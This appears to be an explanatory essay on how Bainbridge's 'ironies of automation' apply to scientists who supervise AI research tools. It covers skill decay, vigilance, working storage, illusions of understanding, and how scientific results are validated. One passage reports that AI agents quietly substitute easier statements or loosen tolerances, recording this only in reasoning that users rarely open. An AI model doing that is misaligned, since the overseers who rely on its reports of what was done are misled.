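# Ironies of automation and scientists who supervise AI research tools

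## Bainbridge's 1983 argument about automated plants

An AI research tool is an AI system that does part of a scientist's work, such as analysing data, writing code, deriving results or choosing experiments. Some are general-purpose language models, like those behind chatbots, and others are models specialised for one field. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, found that scientists use language models mostly for general analysis, coding and preparing manuscripts, and use specialised models for predictions and classifications within a discipline. In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses experiments, robots run them, and the software uses the results to choose the next ones.

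A scientist who supervises such a tool reads its output and decides whether to believe it. Supervising a chatbot largely means asking it for clarification, checks or revisions. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) set out to count these requests among academic users of ChatGPT. In an automated laboratory, some of the work is physical. A liquid-handling robot may transfer samples by itself, but according to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), a technician still loads the plates, replaces the tips and resolves the faults, including some that a person at the bench would have corrected without much thought.

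Chemical plants and aircraft arrived at a similar division of labour decades earlier. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) became one of the most cited accounts of how it affects the people involved. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about process control, which means keeping a running physical process, such as a chemical plant, within its intended limits. She argued that automating a plant leaves its operators to watch the automatic system and rescue the process when that system fails, but removes the practice they need to do either.

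The paper began as a talk at a 1982 conference in Baden-Baden, and the journal *Automatica* published it as a five-page "Brief Paper". Bainbridge argues from other people's studies, an anecdote about a plant she knew and reasoning about what the operator's job requires, rather than from a new experiment. Some steps in her argument have much firmer support than others.

### Irony, monitoring and takeover

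Bainbridge defined an irony as a set of circumstances that produces "the direct opposite of what might be expected". Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, credit her with a stronger definition, in which an irony is a solution that enlarges the problem and leaves things worse. That is closer to her abstract's warning that automation "may expand rather than eliminate problems with the human operator". Under her stated definition, a plant can run better overall after automation and still be ironic if the engineers expected the operator's difficulties to go away and they grew instead.

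The operator of an automated plant still has two kinds of task: monitoring the automatic system to see whether it is working correctly, and taking over when it is not. The operator may also call someone more experienced to take over, but that person may be just as far from the controls. Taking over requires manual skill to steady the process, and diagnosis to find the fault and decide between recovery and shutdown.

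### The argument in seven parts

Bainbridge drew her examples from several industries, but one imagined plant can illustrate all her points. It is based on her remark that an operator out of practice may set a process oscillating. An automatic controller keeps a reactor at a steady temperature by opening and closing a coolant valve. Deposits slowly clog the cooling pipes, and the controller compensates by opening the valve wider over many hours. Eventually the valve reaches the limit its designers allowed, and the temperature starts to rise. An operator who used to control the reactor by hand, but has only watched it for the past two years, switches to manual.

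(1) The operator gets whatever the designer could not automate. Bainbridge writes that designers may regard the operator as unreliable and inefficient and try to eliminate the job. The operator is left with "an arbitrary collection of tasks" and little thought is given to supporting them. In the reactor, normal running and shutdown follow rules, so a machine handles both. No one has written a rule for a drift of unknown cause, so the operator has to deal with it. Hollnagel and Dekker point to an assumption that Bainbridge did not address explicitly, the substitution principle, which holds that a new device has only its intended effects on a system. They object that this is true only when the parts of the system do not interact. A plant and its operator interact all the time, and Bainbridge notes that taking away the easy parts of the job can make the difficult parts harder.

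(2) Unused skills decay. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced and inexperienced process operators moved a plant to a new setting. The experienced operators made the fewest possible adjustments, and the output moved smoothly to its new level. Under the inexperienced operators, it swung around the target. She says manual skill fades without use, especially the judgement of how large a correction to make and when. A formerly experienced operator who has spent long enough monitoring "may now be an inexperienced one".

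She gives no equations, but a little arithmetic shows how the swinging starts. Suppose the reactor is 4 degrees too hot, and each minute the operator corrects according to a reading that is one minute old, because heat takes time to reach the thermometer. Let *e* be the error in degrees and *k* the strength of the correction. Then:

*e*(next minute) = *e*(now) − *k* × *e*(one minute ago)

When *k* is one quarter, the error runs 4, 4, 3, 2, 1.25, 0.75 and fades. When *k* is 1, the error runs 4, 4, 0, −4, −4, 0, 4, 4, and the reactor keeps swinging between too hot and too cold. That setting is tempting because it would exactly cancel the error on the dial. When *k* is above 1, the swings grow. A practised operator knows how strongly to correct and how long the delay is, and can act without waiting for the dial. An operator who is out of practice has to wait, and then cannot easily tell whether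 a bad reading comes from a fault in the plant or a misjudged correction. Undoing misjudged corrections adds work when the plant is already malfunctioning and the operator needs more skill and less to do than usual.

The evidence for this part is weaker than it appears. The studies compared novices with experts. Bainbridge extends their findings to experts whose skills have lapsed by stating that physical skills deteriorate, but she cites no source for this and gives no rate. Researchers measured this deterioration after automation only later.

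(3) Knowledge of the process develops only through use and feedback. After steadying the temperature, the operator has to work out why it drifted, which requires understanding how the reactor behaves. Bainbridge argues that people retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and that people who learn the theory in a classroom, without practical exercises, probably will not understand or remember much of it because they have no working task to attach it to. The operator in the example used to control the reactor manually and may half remember that a slow rise points to the cooling pipes, but a successor who started after the controller was installed has no such experience to draw on.

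The first obstacle is skill decay, the loss of an ability through lack of use. The second is a failure of skill formation, in which a person never develops the ability because a machine does the work that would have provided practice. Bainbridge writes that former manual operators were monitoring the automated plants of her day, and that the plants were "riding on their skills", which later generations could not be expected to have. She reports this only as "some concern" and has no data on any later generation.

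(4) An operator who only monitors lacks working storage, Bainbridge's term for the picture of the current situation that a person builds up by doing the task. Unlike the short-term memory that holds a telephone number, it includes predictions and decisions the operator has already worked out from the readings for later use, and these take time to accumulate. Bainbridge observes that operators of manual plants might come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. The reactor operator doesn't get that time and starts out knowing little more than that the temperature is too high. Someone controlling the reactor by hand would also have known that the valve had been creeping open since the morning.

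(5) Vigilance, or sustained attention to a source on which little happens, fails within about half an hour. Citing the psychologist Norman Mackworth, Bainbridge wrote that this limit on effective visual attention applies even to highly motivated people. She concluded that watching for unlikely faults is "humanly impossible" and has to be left to automatic alarms, which raises the question of who notices when the alarms stop working. Plants traditionally require operators to keep a log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The reactor's display could show the valve position all day, and operators could log it, without anyone noticing that it was changing.

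Mackworth's results support the milder claim that people get worse at keeping watch over time but can still do it. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Research Council, traces the research to the Second World War, when British airborne radar observers hunting submarines over the Bay of Biscay missed more and more signals as their watch went on. In Mackworth's laboratory version, the "Clock Test", detection accuracy fell by about 10 percent after half an hour and then more gradually over the rest of a two-hour session. Many later experiments confirmed the decline, but there are exceptions. In one group of exceptions, which resembles control-room work, people watched between 6 and 36 sources at once, and their performance fell little or not at all over several hours, although they missed signals throughout.

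Mackworth also found that a break, or feedback on performance, could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to pay special attention had no effect. According to *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of about 75 years of this research, psychologists still disagree about the cause of the decline. Watchers may become less able to tell a signal from its background, or more reluctant to report a doubtful one, or they may stop attending to the display. Bainbridge's conclusion depends only on the well-established finding that watchers miss signals.

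(6) A person cannot check a machine that was installed because it decides better than people do, which Bainbridge calls a more serious irony. The operator has to know what correct behaviour looks like, and in a batch process, where the variables follow a planned course over time, that takes special training or special displays. A deeper problem is that if engineers can fully specify a decision, a computer can make it faster and more precisely than a person can, taking more variables into account, so nobody can verify in real time that the computer is following its rules. The operator can judge only whether its decisions seem acceptable, and human judgement is a poor standard for that if the plant uses a computer because human judgement was inadequate.

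If the reactor operator had looked at noon and seen the valve three-quarters open, the operator could not have told whether that setting was right, because the controller takes account of the feed rate and the temperature of the incoming coolant. Bainbridge supports this part of her argument by reasoning alone, and the reasoning depends on the operator checking in real time. She ends the paper by remarking that people without time pressure can be "impressive problem solvers".

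(7) The most reliable systems may need the most operator training. Operators who face frequent alarms gain experience of controlling the process, and of thinking about it, in their normal work. The reactor's controller ran for two years without a fault, so the operator had handled no takeovers before this one. If it had failed once a week, they would have handled about a hundred. The point follows from parts 2 and 3 and is only as strong as they are. Bainbridge is tentative here ("perhaps the final irony"), and she cites no comparison of reliable and unreliable plants.

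### Her remedies

Bainbridge proposed remedies for most of these problems but found drawbacks to nearly all the remedies. Where someone must notice a rare event quickly, the plant needs alarms, "if necessary even alarms on alarms", though too many flashing red lights will confuse the operator. Automatic systems should fail obviously. A controller that compensates for a fault also hides it, as the one in the reactor did, so the system should monitor its variables for unusual movements as well as out-of-range values. If a person must follow a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make them using methods and at a pace the person can follow, even if this is technically less efficient.

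Bainbridge suggested maintaining operators' skills by letting them control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. Operators at one plant she knew of did this on their own initiative, switching the process to manual during the night shift unless managers were present. She took this as a sign of how much skill matters to people whose job is otherwise "very boring but very responsible". Where hands-on periods were impossible, she recommended simulators. A primitive simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. No simulator can present a fault that nobody has foreseen, so she wanted training to concentrate on general strategies. She thought it odd to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply the intelligence.

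Bainbridge thought automatic systems should handle some failures without human involvement. If shutdown is simple and cheap, the plant should shut itself down. If a failure develops within seconds, the plant needs a reliable automatic response. If no such response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process.

She also warned against deliberately making the computer fail more often, a common suggestion for improving vigilance, because operators would stop trusting the computer. She cited a study in which a system performed worse with computer assistance because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their workload.

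### The record since 1983

Strauch, a retired accident investigator, made the fullest comparison of Bainbridge's argument with later events in *Ironies of Automation*, a 2017 retrospective that reuses her title. He drew on accident reports, some from investigations he had worked on at the US National Transportation Safety Board, and found several accidents that closely fit her predictions. He also counted 1,800 scholarly works citing her by late 2016.

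In one, the captain and staff captain of a cruise ship set its automatic navigation system for a sea state that did not match the real one, and the ship began to wander. They widened the steering limits to silence the alarms, which made the wandering worse, then handed over to the second mate and left the bridge. Within minutes the turns grew sharper. The mate took manual control, as operators of automated systems are taught to do, but his corrections caused growing swings that heeled the ship over by 24 degrees and injured 298 of the 4,454 people on board. He did not know about the settings (part 4) and could not tell the system's errors from his own (part 2). The two captains ran back and steadied the ship. They had not understood the settings either, which Strauch counts as an example of an irony that postdates Bainbridge, in which designers add functions faster than companies can train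 people to use them.

On a Boeing 747 over the Pacific, the autopilot masked one engine's loss of power by holding the course with larger and larger inputs. When it reached its limit and disengaged, the aircraft went into a spiralling dive from which the pilots barely recovered. In Michigan in 2010, pipeline operators misread the alarms from a rupture for more than 17 hours. The supervisors they called in got it wrong too, as Bainbridge had said out-of-practice supervisors would. These accidents show that the failures she described occur, but they are little help in estimating how often, because takeovers that go well are seldom investigated.

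Her remedies have a mixed record in Strauch's account. Alarms can overwhelm operators. In 2009, several sounding at once made it harder for the pilots of an Airbus A330 to work out what was wrong, and the aircraft crashed into the Atlantic. The pipeline controllers had trained on simulators, but the exercises had become routine and did not prepare them for the rupture. The airline whose Boeing 777 crashed at San Francisco in 2013 had told its pilots to use full automation as much as possible and had discouraged even occasional hands-on flying.

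Strauch concludes that the ironies remain unresolved. He lists two open problems: how to display several alarms so that operators can find their common cause, and how to maintain manual and diagnostic skills while keeping the benefits of automation. Baxter and colleagues (2012) had reviewed three fields in *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* and found that the technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained. Accidents have nevertheless become rarer. In 1983 the United States commonly had two or three major air transport accidents a year, and when Strauch wrote, the most recent fatal crash of a commercial jet there had been in 2013. He credits better equipment, procedures, oversight and training. This decline does not contradict Bainbridge, because she was describing what happens to the operator's job and did not forecast the total number of accidents.

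Controlled experiments test the argument more directly. Strauch cites one from before Bainbridge's paper in which operators who controlled a system by hand detected its failures better than operators who monitored an automatic version. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, pooled many such studies and found that more automation improves performance while everything works but harms it more when the automation fails. This trade-off is less clearly established for experts in realistic conditions. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested for it with expert operators on realistic control tasks in a full-scale simulator. They did not find it, and they consider the evidence for it weak where the work is complex. Defenders of the trade-off reply that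 the simulation's design and measures limit what the study can show.

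## Writers who apply the argument to science

Most writers who apply Bainbridge's argument to science use parts 2 and 3, on skills that decay or never form. They say less about vigilance and working storage, perhaps because few scientists spend the day watching a display for faults. They mostly write essays and position papers, in which they reason about what is likely to happen to scientists' skills without measuring them.

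### From automation to AI

Mica Endsley, an engineer and former chief scientist of the US Air Force, studies situation awareness, a person's understanding of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. The idea overlaps with Bainbridge's working storage. In *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, Endsley (2023) argues that parts 2 and 4 apply to AI as they did to older automation. People still lose skills and awareness, and still have to correct the machine. These problems come from the change in the person's role, so they arise whether programmers wrote the machine's rules or a learning algorithm extracted patterns from data.

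She also states part 7 more firmly than Bainbridge, who offered it only as a possibility. Her "automation conundrum", a summary of about thirty years of research, is that the more automated and reliable a system is, the less likely its overseers are to know what they need to know and to be able to take over.

Endsley then adds five ironies specific to AI. The one that has held up least well is that AI "is still not that intelligent". In 2023 she described ChatGPT as an excellent mimic. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, refers to an AI-derived solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. The other four ironies do not depend on AI being weak, and according to Endsley they get worse as it improves.

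Users struggle to form an accurate picture of a system that has no readable rules and may change after they have learned how it behaves. The limits and biases of a more capable system are also less obvious, and people start their own search from its recommendation, which the search then tends to confirm. Fluent language makes these problems worse. She told the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Five AI paradoxes* that users of a chatbot do not know what its sources are or whether it has mixed errors in with correct facts.

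The remaining irony concerns how people compensate for an unreliable machine. They normally pay more attention when they feel they have lost track, but this works only if they can tell when that has happened. Endsley cites her meta-analysis of 37 studies, which found a very poor correlation between people's measured awareness and their estimates of it. She also cites a study of Tesla drivers in which 46 percent believed Autopilot improved their awareness and 45 percent reported more complacency.

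Her accident evidence comes from cockpits, power grids and oil drilling, where the supervisor cannot pause events. She gives good reasons to think the older ironies apply to AI in such settings. Applying them to scientists takes a further argument, because a scientist can set a doubtful result aside for a week. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) similarly extends the ironies to AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by themselves. It also adds part 3 of the argument, that people may never acquire the basic skills for the tasks they give to agents, although they need solid knowledge of the field to step in when an agent fails.

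### Newcomers in the self-driving laboratory

da Silva, Du and Eyal (2026), in *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight*, apply Bainbridge and Endsley directly to self-driving laboratories. An experienced scientist who supervises one can still draw on tacit knowledge, the know-how that comes with practice and is hard to write down. A scientist who trained among the robots may have none. Their examples are how a pipette "feels" when something is off, the quirks of particular reagents, and a sense of when to doubt an automated result. That last ability is the one a supervisor needs most.

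This is Bainbridge's worry about plants "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, applied to senior scientists. Da Silva and colleagues expect the seniors to lose their skills too, only later. They also describe what the skill consists of and argue that even routine-looking chemistry depends on it. For instance, a chemist who plans a synthesis has to decide which reactive parts of a molecule to mask temporarily and when to unmask them, and written procedures leave out much of the reasoning behind such choices. They also blame research policy, which in their view rewards output from AI and underfunds the slow work of validation. Overreliance on AI then lets in systematic errors that deskilled scientists fail to recognise.

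The article extends the argument to science only by analogy and example. It has no evidence that newcomers to automated laboratories lack these abilities, or that they miss more errors as a result. Its main cautionary example, a Berkeley laboratory called the A-Lab, does not supply that evidence, because the article's account does not match the published correction. The article also leaves out the possibility that newcomers will learn different signs of trouble. Someone who reads a robot's pressure records every day might learn to spot a blocked pipette tip without ever having felt one.

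*When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) gives a reason why science may be more exposed than a chemical plant. Much scientific apprenticeship grows out of delegated work. Senior scientists are short of time, so they hand routine jobs to juniors, who pick up methods, judgement and a sense of "what deserves a second look". Nobody has to plan this training, because juniors learn by doing the work. Once an agent can do the routine job, the senior scientist no longer has that reason to give it to a student. The paper concludes that institutions will need deliberate ways to develop the same judgement, but leaves the effect on the next generation to another essay.

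Several authors who favour automating research raise the same problem without resolving it. Tomašev and colleagues expect human scientists to move from doing experiments to directing and overseeing AI systems. They note that this requires experts who developed their intuitions on hard problems, and ask where such people will come from. *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (2026), which presents a system that proposes and tests psychological theories, says that a shortage of such experts would leave fewer people qualified to validate what these systems produce.

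### How good the machine has to be

In *Automating the Practice of Science*, Musslick, Bartlett and colleagues (2024) cite Bainbridge for a "paradox of automation", in which human oversight becomes more vital as an automated system becomes more efficient. People contribute less often, but each contribution matters more. The paradox combines part 1, the leftover tasks, with something close to part 7. Musslick and colleagues expect it to hold for complex and uncertain tasks, such as reviewing literature or deciding which research to fund. They also warn that one error inside an automated system can set off others until someone corrects it or switches the system off.

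They draw a more reassuring lesson from the paradox than Bainbridge did, taking it to show the "lasting importance of human expertise". They leave out her point that the operator also becomes less able to do the job. They discuss training separately, as teaching scientists to work with automated systems and evaluate the output. They also say that writing a literature review helps young scientists build their conceptual framework, and that overusing language models puts this at risk, but they do not connect this to the paradox. They largely assume that an argument about industrial plants also applies to science.

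Their useful addition is to state the assumption on which the paradox rests, which is that the automation makes mistakes. If it were flawless, nobody would need to oversee it. Most real tools will fall somewhere in between, and there the outcome depends on two rates. Let *p* be the share of results that a tool gets wrong and *c* the share of those errors that its supervisor catches. The share of results that are wrong without anyone noticing is then:

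*u* = *p* × (1 − *c*)

A better tool can leave more errors unnoticed if scientists get out of practice at checking, as an example with invented numbers shows. If a tool gets 10 percent of its results wrong and a practised scientist catches 80 percent of the errors, 2 percent of results are wrong and unnoticed. If a better tool gets only 4 percent wrong, but the scientist is now out of practice and catches 40 percent of the errors, the unnoticed share rises to 2.4 percent. A tool that gets 1 percent wrong leaves fewer unnoticed errors than either, even if nobody checks its results. Lost skill therefore does the most harm while tools are good enough to put people out of practice but still wrong often enough that people need to check them.

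Musslick and colleagues expect that automation could speed up research by several orders of magnitude and overwhelm peer review. They suggest that journals could require a human author's critical evaluation with every machine-generated article. Even if the rate of unnoticed error fell to a fifth of its old level, a tenfold increase in results would double the number of wrong results entering the literature each year. Whether that is a loss overall depends on how much the correct results are worth, which Bainbridge's argument does not cover.

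Ross King, one of Musslick's co-authors, built Adam with his group, a robot that formed and tested its own hypotheses about yeast genes. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* he predicts that AI will make science faster, cheaper and more reproducible, and he thinks the field is ahead of schedule for Nobel-quality discoveries by 2050. Yet he too describes an automation paradox in the apprenticeship of scientists, which is part 3 of Bainbridge's argument. His list of things that people still do better than machines includes telling important questions from merely tractable ones and "tacit experimental understanding", which Da Silva and colleagues fear newcomers will never gain. King's position shows that one can take the training problem seriously without doubting the machines, though it does not show how large the problem is.

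### Knowledge that the machine lacks too

In part 6 of Bainbridge's argument, the machine decides better than its supervisor. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) applies this point to science, comparing the scientist to a craftsman who becomes an operator, watching a system too complex for any one person to grasp. By contrast, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in their position paper, *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, that language models learn from published work and that this work leaves out much of what experienced researchers know.

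Bisht and colleagues' running example is the search for solid materials that could replace the liquid in a battery. People in the field know which recipes produce unwanted by-products that the published protocol never mentions, which conductivity readings are artefacts of the sample's shape, and which materials several groups have tried and quietly dropped. The papers used to train a model contain only the tidy results. Bisht and colleagues conclude that AI should work as a "co-scientist", with people supplying judgement where the models are most limited.

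This is part 1 of Bainbridge's argument applied to science, since the scientist is left with whatever the machine cannot do. The case for applying it to science is detailed, but it rests on the machine's shortcomings rather than the supervisor's. Combined with da Silva and colleagues' argument, it implies that nobody in the laboratory will have the tacit knowledge if the tool never had it and the next generation of supervisors does not acquire it.

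An obvious remedy is to have a second model check the first, but one of Bisht and colleagues' experiments suggests that a second model adds less than a second scientist might. They gave 12 models from four companies about a hundred papers in materials science and biology and asked for new hypotheses that would extend each one. Hypotheses from different companies' models were nearly as alike as repeated answers from one model. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, hypotheses for the materials papers scored 0.64 between companies and 0.72 within a model. Asking ten models instead of one raised the effective number of distinct hypotheses only from 2.9 to 3.6. However, the experiment had no human comparison, and it didn't measure errors in analysis, which could differ between two models that propose similar hypotheses.

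Some of the missing knowledge may also be easier to recover than the argument implies. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which chemists trained a model on their unpublished failed syntheses, and the model then chose reaction conditions better than experienced chemists did. Such failures are missing from the training data because nobody publishes them, but a self-driving laboratory could record every one. Knowledge that people cannot put into words is harder to collect, so Bisht and colleagues suggest videos of laboratory work with comments from experienced researchers. They limit their claim to the natural sciences, since in mathematics a proof-checking program can confirm a result or report an error within seconds.

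### Illusions of understanding

In 2024 the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett raised a different worry in a *Nature* paper, that scientists who use AI may believe they understand more than they do. HealthExec's *3 ‘illusions,’ 3 ‘visions’ that AI-using researchers need to know to avoid* quotes their warning of a phase of science "in which we produce more but understand less". They think the danger would remain even if AI stopped making factual errors.

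Messeri and Crockett explained the mechanism in a Scientific American interview, *Too Much Trust in AI Poses Unexpected Threats to the Scientific Process*. Psychologists already knew of an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people mistake knowledge around them for their own. Someone with a search engine may confuse having access to an answer with knowing it, and students who answer test questions with an AI assistant overestimate their grasp of the topic. Messeri and Crockett add two more illusions. Under the illusion of exploratory breadth, scientists may think the questions AI can handle are all the questions worth asking. Under the illusion of objectivity, they may assume that a tool has no point of view, or that it has every point of view at once.

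An illusion of understanding and skill decay can each happen without the other. Bainbridge's operators who switched their plant to manual at night presumably knew that their skills needed practice. A scientist with an illusion of understanding may have lost no skill but never understood the result. The combination is worse than either alone, because people who think they still understand the work have no reason to practise it.

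It would also be hard to detect. Bainbridge's reactor operator finds out on taking over, when the temperature starts to swing. A scientist who asks an AI tool for an analysis may never have such a moment, because the result looks competent every time. The scientist then has to rely on a sense of having followed the reasoning, which the illusion distorts. Endsley's finding that people misjudge their own awareness also suggests that this sense is unreliable, though it concerns awareness of a changing situation rather than the grasp of a theory. Colleagues might notice, but Messeri and Crockett expect "monocultures" in which AI tools replace some of the varied people who would have spotted a false assumption.

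Miao Dongjing, a researcher at China's National Institute of Metrology, makes a more specific prediction in Guangming Daily's *有了AI，人的科研能力是否会退化* (2026), an exchange among six scientists on whether AI will erode research ability. Miao thinks that people who stop working through the data and logic themselves lose the context they need for judgement, and may not notice. In Miao's view, they first lose their sense of where an error might be. Correcting a known error follows standard procedures, but suspecting one takes intuition built up over years. Miao offers no data, but the idea is testable. If Miao is right, heavy users of AI should still be able to fix errors that others point out, but should find fewer themselves.

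Crockett (2026), in *Making Automation Work for Social Scientists*, argues that the risks of automation come from outsourcing scientific judgement to the tools and to the companies that control them. Companies adjust their models without announcing it, so a researcher's knowledge of a tool's weaknesses can go out of date. Endsley made a similar point about systems that keep learning. Crockett, whose laboratory uses machine learning, recommends tools built for specific tasks and open models with clear documentation. These would make a tool's output easier to check, but would not by themselves maintain researchers' skills.

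The evidence for the illusions is uneven. Psychological experiments support the general tendency to mistake available knowledge for one's own. Professional scientists may be less prone to it in their own specialty, because they have to defend their work to other specialists. They may also be more prone to it, because they are used to relying on colleagues' expertise. Messeri and Crockett present the two illusions they added as risks, and the interview includes no measurements of either.

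### The view that skills change

Other scientists think that the skills people need are changing but that research ability as a whole will not decline. Chen Xiaole, a vice-dean of pharmacy at Fujian Medical University, states this view most plainly in the *Guangming Daily* exchange. Early in Chen's career, isolating one active peptide (a short chain of amino acids) from a natural extract took weeks or months, and the chemist had to work out its sequence fragment by fragment. In a newer project Chen describes, a Chinese team faced thousands of sequences from a marine product and used AI-assisted screening to narrow 96 strong candidates to 20 for laboratory tests. In Chen's own work, such tools help decide early which samples are worth pursuing. Chen insists that the tools must show their reasoning, and concludes that the meaning of research ability changes as tools evolve.

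Zhang Zhengde, of the Institute of High Energy Physics in Beijing, reports a similar shift at large research facilities. AI now turns certain X-ray measurements into three-dimensional structures in seconds instead of hours, and scientists spend more of their time setting the direction, specifying physical constraints and judging results at critical points. Zhang responds to the worry about tacit knowledge by arguing that researchers who automate an experiment have to turn what they knew only from experience into explicit models and rules. Some know-how might therefore survive better in an automated laboratory than if it were left with people who will retire.

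These are serious points, but both accounts describe better output, and Bainbridge never denied that automation improves output while it works. Chen also learned to purify and identify peptides by hand before the screening tools arrived. In Bainbridge's terms, Chen is a former manual operator, so the example provides little evidence about a student who starts with the screening tools.

A stronger case for the view comes from skills that science has already given up. Musslick and colleagues mention old statistics textbooks full of shortcuts for calculating by hand. Hardly anyone needs these now, and few people would call that a loss. *Automating the science of mind* also notes that new software has routinely let scientists work at a higher level of abstraction. If AI is another step of this kind, much of the skill decay that worries Bainbridge's followers will happen but do no harm.

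Writers disagree about whether people can learn to judge research without doing the routine parts of it. Statisticians could give up hand calculation and still judge whether a test suited the data, because practice in calculating had helped little with that judgment. *The Research Guide* (2026), which proposes a profession of research mentors, argues that people who direct AI systems and catch their errors will have to learn to do so by doing research under guidance. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites an economic analysis by Autor and Thompson, in which automation raises the expertise a job demands if it removes the least expert tasks and lowers it if it removes the most expert ones. This test is sensible for people already in the job, but it overlooks how much newcomers can learn from tasks that require little expertise. For example, washing out a failed preparation takes little expertise,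 but a student who has done it ten times may know why the preparation fails.

The position of Ye Tao, an engineer at the China University of Mining and Technology in Beijing, falls between the two camps. Ye's group combines data from cameras and motion sensors, whose clocks can be out of sync by a few milliseconds. A student once had to ask where the error came from, how much an error of a given size mattered, and whether to correct it in hardware or software. Now the student can ask an AI tool for a fix without asking when it will fail. Ye thinks researchers who hand over the problem, the plan, the code and the interpretation will slowly lose the ability to work independently. But Ye also thinks those who define the problem and the standard of proof themselves, and then ask the AI to argue against their conclusions, may think harder than before.

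Chen Xi, who maps the brains of zebrafish larvae at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, works in the second way. Chen's team has to align images of 22,887 thin slices, and small errors accumulate from one slice to the next. When the team could not improve the alignment, Chen asked a language model what would follow if the errors were systematic instead of random. The model listed several possible causes for the team to check one by one, including mechanical drift and differences in staining. The list was useful, but Chen already knew before asking that errors can be systematic.

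If Ye is right, AI will widen the differences between scientists. A study that compares their average skill before and after they adopt AI could then find no change, even though some improved and others declined.

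## How checking a scientific result differs from supervising a plant

Validating a scientific result means checking whether it is correct and supports the claims based on it. A scientist who validates the output of an AI research tool is in much the same position as Bainbridge's operator, except that the operator supervises a running process and the scientist checks a finished product. This difference makes her argument weaker for science than for a chemical plant in some ways and stronger in others.

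### Time to think

A reactor keeps heating up while its operator thinks, but a data analysis stays the same while a scientist who doubts it rereads it, reruns the code or asks a colleague. This weakens the parts of the argument in "Ironies of Automation" that depend on time pressure.

Vigilance (part 5) matters less because a reader who misses a mistake can still find it days later, whereas a radar observer who missed a submarine had probably lost it. Some of the problem remains, because reading two hundred analyses to find a few bad ones is dull, and Bainbridge thought operators stop monitoring a machine effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time.

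Working storage (part 4) matters less because a scientist can use stored data, code and notes to reconstruct what happened. Natasha Latysheva, a computational biologist interviewed for Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), expects scientists to start the day by reviewing the experiments and analyses their AI agents ran overnight. They would begin knowing as little as the reactor operator did at takeover, but could spend the morning catching up.

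Checking a result works only if scientists look at a record that contains what they need. An AI agent makes many small decisions during research, such as replacing a statement with an easier one or loosening a tolerance. According to *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026), these decisions appear in the agent's written reasoning, which most users never open. Someone who had done the analysis by hand would already know about them.

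One of the two reasons for Part 6 does not apply when there is no deadline. Bainbridge said that nobody can verify in real time that a computer is following its rules, but a person with enough time can go through its decisions one by one. She also remarked that people can be impressive problem solvers without time pressure but are less effective under it. Her argument therefore applies to science to the extent that scientists are short of time. It applies most directly to self-driving laboratories, where each result determines the next experiment and an unnoticed fault can misdirect a whole night's work.

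### Experiment as a referee

Part 6 also rests on the claim that human judgement is a poor standard for checking a machine that judges better than people do. Giving the person more time does not solve this problem, but running an experiment sometimes can.

Gary Peltz of Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a form of scarring. He picked two candidates based on his review of the literature and decades of expertise. Co-Scientist, an AI agent that generates and ranks hypotheses, picked three. According to Google DeepMind, which built the agent, neither of Peltz's drugs helped in tests on live human liver cells, while two of the agent's drugs blocked the fibrosis and promoted regeneration. Five drugs are too few to show who chooses better in general. But Peltz could check the agent's choices without being a better judge of drugs than the agent, because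 the test results didn't depend on the judgment of either. A plant operator can seldom run such a test, because nobody can let a reactor overheat to check whether the controller's decision was correct.

Experiments answer part 6 only where someone has the resources to run them. Google DeepMind's main argument is that AI agents have made hypotheses easy to produce while testing remains slow, because cells still need time to grow and reactions to finish. An experiment is also a less independent check if the same AI tool designs it and interprets the measurements.

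### Results that are cheap to check

Some results are far easier to check than to find. A well-known example from July 2026 is a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open since 1939. The conjecture is about maps that use polynomial formulas to send each point of a space to another point. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches or shrinks volume near each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first.

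Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced on social media that this was false. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* reports that he had used the company's language model Fable 5. The counterexample sends a point (*x*, *y*, *z*) to a point with these three coordinates:

(1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)

*y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)

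2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

A reader can check half of the claim by hand. At the point (0, 0, −1/4), every term with *x* or *y* as a factor vanishes, and the output is (−1/4, 0, 0). At the point (1, −3/2, 13/2), both 1 + *xy* and 4 + 3*xy* equal −1/2. The first coordinate of the output is then −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, and the other two coordinates are zero. Two different inputs give the same output, so the map has no inverse. Checking the other half of the claim, that the determinant is −2 everywhere, takes a brief calculation.

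Finding the map was much harder. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, notes that the determinant could have been a polynomial of degree 18. For the determinant to be constant, 1,329 coefficients had to be zero, and a general polynomial of the map's degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust. He thought a brute-force search was highly unlikely to find such a map.

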